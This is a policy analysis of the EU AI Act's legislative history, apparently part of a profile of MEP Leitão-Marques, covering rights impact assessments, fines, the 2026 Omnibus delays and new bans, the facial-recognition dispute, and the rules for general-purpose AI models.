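The Commission's proposal put most duties on providers. IMCO-LIBE 666 argues that deployers know better than providers where they will use a system and whom it will affect. IMCO-LIBE 2079 would therefore have required deployers to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it.

Suppose a city wants to use AI to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. It would have had to take these steps:

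1. Describe the system's purpose, where and for how long the city will use it, and which groups it will affect.
2. Check that this use is legal and assess its likely effects on fundamental rights, vulnerable groups and the environment. As a public authority, the city would also consider democracy, the rule of law and public spending.
3. Write a detailed plan to reduce the harms it has found, such as wrongly investigating single parents more often than others.
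4. Notify the authorities, involve representatives of the people affected, and give bodies such as equality and data protection agencies six weeks to respond.
5. If it cannot find a plan to reduce the harms, refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.
6. Publish the results, which only public authorities would have to do.

The city would have to repeat this for each new use. The duty not to use a system is the strongest part of the proposal, but it depends on the deployer's own judgment. A city that wrote a plausible but ineffective plan could go ahead unless an authority intervened. The consultation would make this less likely, because outsiders could point out the plan's weaknesses before anyone was harmed.

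Parliament's 2023 position kept the six-week consultation period and the duty not to use a system without a plan to reduce its harms, but exempted small companies from the consultation. The final Article 27 requires an assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that uses AI to hire people does not have to do one. Deployers covered by the article must still describe the risks, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, and send the results to an authority. Recital 96 only suggests consulting the people affected, and Article 27 does not expressly forbid using a system whose harms the deployer cannot reduce.

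Companies also have to assess risks under data protection law, so a common objection is that they do the same work twice. The Omnibus addresses this by letting deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment.

### Fines

For a banned practice, the maximum fine is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the percentage decides the maximum in all four versions:

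- The Commission's proposal set €30 million or 6%, so the maximum would have been €120 million.
- IMCO-LIBE 2828 set €50 million or 10%, which gives €200 million.
- Parliament's 2023 position set €40 million or 7%, which gives €140 million.
- The final Act sets €35 million or 7%, as the unofficial reference page *Chapter II* also notes, so the maximum is again €140 million.

The difference is much larger for a small company. A company with an annual turnover of €10 million could have faced a fine of up to €50 million under IMCO-LIBE 2828. The final Act applies the lower of the two limits to small and medium-sized companies, so the maximum is €700,000. IMCO-LIBE 2865 would also have deleted a company's size and market share from the factors authorities consider when setting fines. Authorities would still have had to keep fines proportionate, but the amendments gave small companies little explicit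 protection.

Other amendments would have raised the lower fines too. IMCO-LIBE 2832 would have allowed fines of up to €40 million or 8% for breaking the rules on data quality, and IMCO-LIBE 2849 up to €30 million or 6% for most other breaches. The final Act has no separate fine for data quality, and its maximum for most other breaches is €15 million or 3%, less than the Commission had proposed. It is stricter than her amendments only towards the EU's own institutions, which can be fined up to €1.5 million for a banned practice, compared with €1 million in IMCO-LIBE 2894.

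### The 2026 delay and the new ban

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Most high-risk rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include employers' duty to inform workers and the fundamental rights impact assessment.

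The European Parliament and Council give late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons. IMCO-LIBE 2179 instead required outside assessment where standards were missing. That might have protected people sooner, but it too depended on institutions that were not ready.

The delay could also have lasting effects. If a provider sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

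The Omnibus also adds two bans to Article 5. One covers "nudification" tools, which create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Council and Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026.

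A provider breaks the new rules if it sells a system for making such material, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material with its system and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A general image generator with effective filters therefore remains legal, but anyone who uses it to make the banned material breaks the rules, even if they have to get around the filters.

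None of the amendments Leitão-Marques co-signed proposed a ban on nudification tools, but several, such as IMCO-LIBE 1594, would have made providers consider foreseeable as well as intended uses, as the new bans do. IMCO-LIBE 2965 would have required a yearly review of the list of bans, where the Commission had proposed one only for Annex III. The final Act includes that review in Article 112, and the Omnibus refers to it when explaining why Article 5 needed to change.

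## 2023 and 2024: biometric identification, general-purpose models and the votes

Leitão-Marques spoke about the AI Act once in plenary, for about a minute, and did not mention facial recognition or ChatGPT, two of the main subjects of 2023. She voted for Parliament's draft position in committee in May 2023, but her individual votes in the full Parliament are unconfirmed. Her amendments address only peripheral parts of the dispute over facial recognition. She co-signed proposals on general-purpose AI months before ChatGPT appeared, and parts of them resemble the final law.

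### The speech of 13 June 2023

She spoke near the end of the debate, in the "catch the eye" slot, when members who are not on their group's speaking list can ask the chair for a minute to speak. *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023), the Irish edition of the European Parliament's verbatim record, gives her speech in Portuguese. A former minister of administrative modernisation, she began with four uses of AI in public policy that were being developed in Portugal: detecting patterns of addiction in online gambling, forecasting how many patients will arrive at hospital emergency departments, preventing failure at school, and managing EU funds.

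She then gave two examples of the risks, an insurer that refuses a customer only because of the neighbourhood they live in and a smart toy that puts a child in danger. In her view, the law balanced preventing risk with innovation, giving companies more certainty and citizens more confidence. She hoped it would be flexible enough to keep up with the technology and stay relevant for a long time.

The toy was the Commission's example from 2021. The insurance example is closer to her own IMCO-LIBE 3139. Home insurance is not on the final high-risk list, so software that rejects customers because of their postcode would escape the high-risk rules. One of her good examples, a tool that predicts which pupils will fail, might be on the list, because it could come close to the systems in Annex III that assess what level of education a person should receive.

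In her speech she repeated none of the stricter demands from the amendments she had co-signed a year earlier. This is weak evidence that she had changed her mind, because the committees had already settled the text and a minute at the end of a long debate was a poor opportunity to reopen it.

Carlos Zorrinho, another Portuguese Socialist, added a written statement to the record, but Leitão-Marques did not. There is no known interview, column or written explanation of vote by her on the Act.

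### Her votes

The clearest record is from the joint IMCO-LIBE vote on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes of 11 May 2023* (2023) lists her among the 83 members who voted for the draft position, with 7 against and 12 abstaining. The document covers only the final vote. Members had voted separately on the ban on biometric identification, which the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) opposed. Agence Europe reports that the ban passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions, but does not name the voters.

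The full Parliament adopted the position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric*. The official minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act ***I (vote)* (2023), do not show how each member voted. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 separate votes held that day before the vote on the whole text, including one on the ban on live identification. No record has been found of how Leitão-Marques voted on any of these or on the whole text.

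The S&D Group's line does not establish Leitão-Marques's own position, because its members were not all satisfied with the text. The group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* presents the ban on live facial recognition as one of the priorities the group had secured. But Mihai Tudose, a Romanian member of the group, wrote that the text did not always find the best balance between human rights and the use of AI against crime and terrorism.

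On 13 March 2024, Parliament approved the final agreement by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to Parliament's voting data, no S&D member voted against, no Portuguese member abstained, and one Portuguese member did not vote. Leitão-Marques therefore either voted for the Act or was the Portuguese member who did not vote.

### Biometric identification in her amendments

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features, such as the way they walk, with a database. Police can do this live, with cameras in a station, or afterwards, with recordings. The Commission proposed to ban live use by police in public places, with exceptions for finding victims and missing children, preventing an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, and locating people suspected of serious crimes.

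That ban was in Article 5(1)(d) of the proposal. Parltrack lists no amendment to it under Leitão-Marques's name, but does list two of hers that concern related provisions.

IMCO-LIBE 491 deletes recital 22, under which police could use the exceptions only in countries whose national law expressly allowed it. The deletion is weak evidence that she wanted a ban without exceptions. Anyone who wanted such a ban would have deleted the recital, since it would have had nothing left to explain, but the deletion alone would not have removed any exceptions.

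JURI 490 would have expanded the Commission's definition of publicly accessible spaces to include virtual places as well as physical ones. The amendment could have extended the ban to police use of live facial recognition on participants in an open online meeting. The final Act's definition covers only physical places, and recital 19 expressly excludes online spaces.

### The dispute over live facial recognition

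A week before the June vote, the EPP tabled amendments to bring back the Commission's exceptions. Its best argument was that police have little time to save an abducted child. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the group, told Parliament that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing. If a camera could recognise the child or the abductor at a railway station, the police might arrive in time. Several of his colleagues stressed that a judge would have to approve each use. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian liberal, added that a total ban would stop companies from developing the technology in Europe.

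Opponents replied that a live system has to scan everyone who walks past to find one person. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens/EFA group, pointed out that courts are looking for thousands of people at any time, so there would always be a reason to leave the cameras on. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) makes the same argument and notes that the Commission's list of serious crimes was long enough to include smuggling exotic plants. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the same group, asked members to imagine the worst politician in their country in control of such a system.

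Breyer also said that up to 99% of the suspicions these systems raise are false. Even a fairly accurate system can produce that rate. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, one of them is wanted, and the system wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. It will flag about 100 innocent people along with the wanted one, so about 99% of its alerts will be wrong. The harm depends on how officers respond. They can dismiss many false alerts in seconds by comparing two photographs, but they may stop innocent passengers if they trust the system without checking.

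Other arguments against the technology were weaker. Petar Vitanov, the S&D shadow rapporteur, described a Pentagon test in which soldiers evaded an AI system by turning somersaults or hiding under cardboard boxes, and concluded that criminals would always find a way to hide. But that system was meant to detect whether a human was present, not to recognise faces, and somersaulting through a station would usually attract attention.

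The EPP and its opponents disagreed mainly about what a judge would be approving. The EPP had in mind a search for one person, which a court can limit in time and place. Its opponents were thinking of the network of cameras and databases that must exist before any such search, and which a later government could use differently. Both descriptions are accurate, so the choice between them depends largely on how much one trusts future governments to keep the limits.

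Benifei replied that police could still search recordings for a missing child with a judge's permission. This only partly meets Lenaers's objection, because he was worried about delay and the law treats footage as recorded only after a "significant delay". Lenaers's statistic, however, shows that speed matters, not that live facial recognition finds abducted children. Benifei said that the cameras had no proven benefit for public safety, and nobody in the debate cited a case to the contrary.

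The groups also argued about whether the EPP had broken a deal. According to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*, the amendments came as a surprise because the EPP had already obtained the exception for recordings as a compromise. Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, replied that the group had always said it would ask for separate votes on missing children and terrorism, and had done so in committee too.

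Parliament rejected the amendments and kept the ban. Euronews (2023) reports a vote of 335 to 235, a majority of 100, whereas EDRi puts the majorities in the biometric votes at between 38 and 94. An attempt to extend the ban to systems that detect suspicious behaviour, like those France was planning for the 2024 Olympics, failed by 27 votes.

### What became of the ban

The Council wanted even wider exceptions than the Commission. In the final round of negotiations in December 2023, Parliament gave up the full ban in return for tighter conditions. The round lasted 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). The table shows how the main rules changed.

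| Use in public places | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned | Banned, with three narrower exceptions |
| Live, by companies | High-risk | Banned | High-risk |
| Recordings, by police | High-risk | Banned, except for serious crimes and with a court's permission | High-risk, usually with permission |

Under Article 5(1)(h) of the final Act, police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in 16 kinds of crime, such as murder and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The Commission's proposal used a list of 32 kinds of crime and a three-year threshold.

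Police may use live identification only to look for a specific person, and they must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the data. These rules apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing live identification. The safeguard in recital 22, which IMCO-LIBE 491 would have deleted, therefore survived and is now in Article 5.

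Parliament conceded more on biometric searches of recordings. Pingen (2023) notes in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* that Parliament's 2023 position allowed these searches only to prosecute serious crimes and only with a judge's prior approval. Article 26(10) of the final Act allows them for any criminal offence. Police can request permission up to 48 hours after they start, and an administrative authority can grant it if its decision is binding and subject to court review.

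Police do not need permission for the "initial identification" of a suspect. If a camera films an unknown man robbing a petrol station, officers can compare his face with a police database without asking anyone. Once they know who he is, they need permission to trace him through recordings from cameras across the city. The first step is probably more common in ordinary police work, so the exemption is large.

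The rules for live identification already apply, but Article 26(10) is among the postponed high-risk rules. Until December 2027, police use of recordings therefore depends on data protection law and national law.

### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal classified AI by its intended purpose. This works for software that scores exams, but a language model can write poems, summarise medical records or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for. As Benifei told Parliament in the June debate, the original text had left out systems like ChatGPT.

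Leitão-Marques and her co-signatories began addressing the gap in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. JURI 395 and 760 would have introduced information duties and registration for general-purpose AI. JURI 467 would have made anyone who adapted a general system for a particular use responsible for it.

A small firm might turn a large language model into a tool for deciding which hospital patients to see first. It makes sense to hold the firm responsible, because it knows how the hospital will use the tool. But the firm did not train the model, may not know what data went into it, and cannot easily correct its faults. Holding it responsible is therefore fair only if the model's developer also has to share information. The amendments make such firms responsible and require developers to share information, but they leave most of the burden on the smaller company.

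In June 2022 she co-signed IMCO-LIBE amendments 601 and 3238, which took a much stricter approach to AI-generated content. They would have classified certain AI systems that generate text or deepfakes as high-risk. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, often of real people. Benifei and Tudorache had proposed something similar in their April draft report. The advantage was that developers would have had to test their systems for risks before selling them. But a general chatbot can produce a fake news article as easily as a birthday greeting, and if the first ability made it high-risk, many harmless uses would have come under the same rules.

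Parliament abandoned this approach in 2023. The German liberal Svenja Hahn said in the debate that negotiators had chosen quality standards for generative AI over bans or a high-risk label. Article 50 of the final Act relies mainly on transparency. Providers must mark generated content in a form that machines can detect, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The duty to disclose covers text only if it is published on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

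Labels help people who would otherwise be misled by accident, but a fraudster will not add one and may try to remove the machine-readable mark. Lawmakers have since accepted that labels are not enough for sexual deepfakes, and the Omnibus bans "nudification" tools. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left welcomed the ban even though they had opposed reopening the Act.

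### From foundation models to the 10^25 threshold

Article 28b of Parliament's 2023 position put duties directly on the developers of foundation models, whatever the model's size and whether or not it was open source. They would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data, and have independent experts help evaluate the model. They would also have had to give companies building on the model the necessary information, and register it in an EU database. These last two duties resemble JURI 395 and 760. Developers of generative models would also have had to prevent illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

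Tudorache told the plenary that all the political groups agreed on these rules. But in November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, which would initially carry no fines. They argued that the law should regulate how people use a model, because that is where the risk lies. They also argued that heavy obligations would hurt young European developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, as they tried to catch up with American companies.

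Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules. Without them, thousands of smaller companies would each have had to deal with problems that only the model's developer could fix. This argument is strong for defects in the model itself, such as biased training data, but weaker for risks from a particular use, which the developer may be unable to foresee.

The compromise created two levels of duties. Under Article 53, all providers of general-purpose models must document their models, provide information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

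Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The three governments also got the codes they wanted, but with a different role. Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the binding rules.

Article 51 presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

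training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25, which would exceed the threshold.

The threshold is useful because developers can estimate the figure before training starts. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods let developers get more ability out of the same number of operations. Under Article 52, a provider can therefore argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, which is the kind of flexibility Leitão-Marques had hoped for in her speech.

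The final Act dropped registration for general-purpose models, though the Commission must publish a list of those with systemic risk. Article 25 kept the idea behind JURI 467. A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider and can evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a problem, it can require the provider to comply or reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

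The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most of the rest of the Act. The EU therefore has a central supervisor for these models, but not the independent agency that Leitão-Marques had supported in JURI. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
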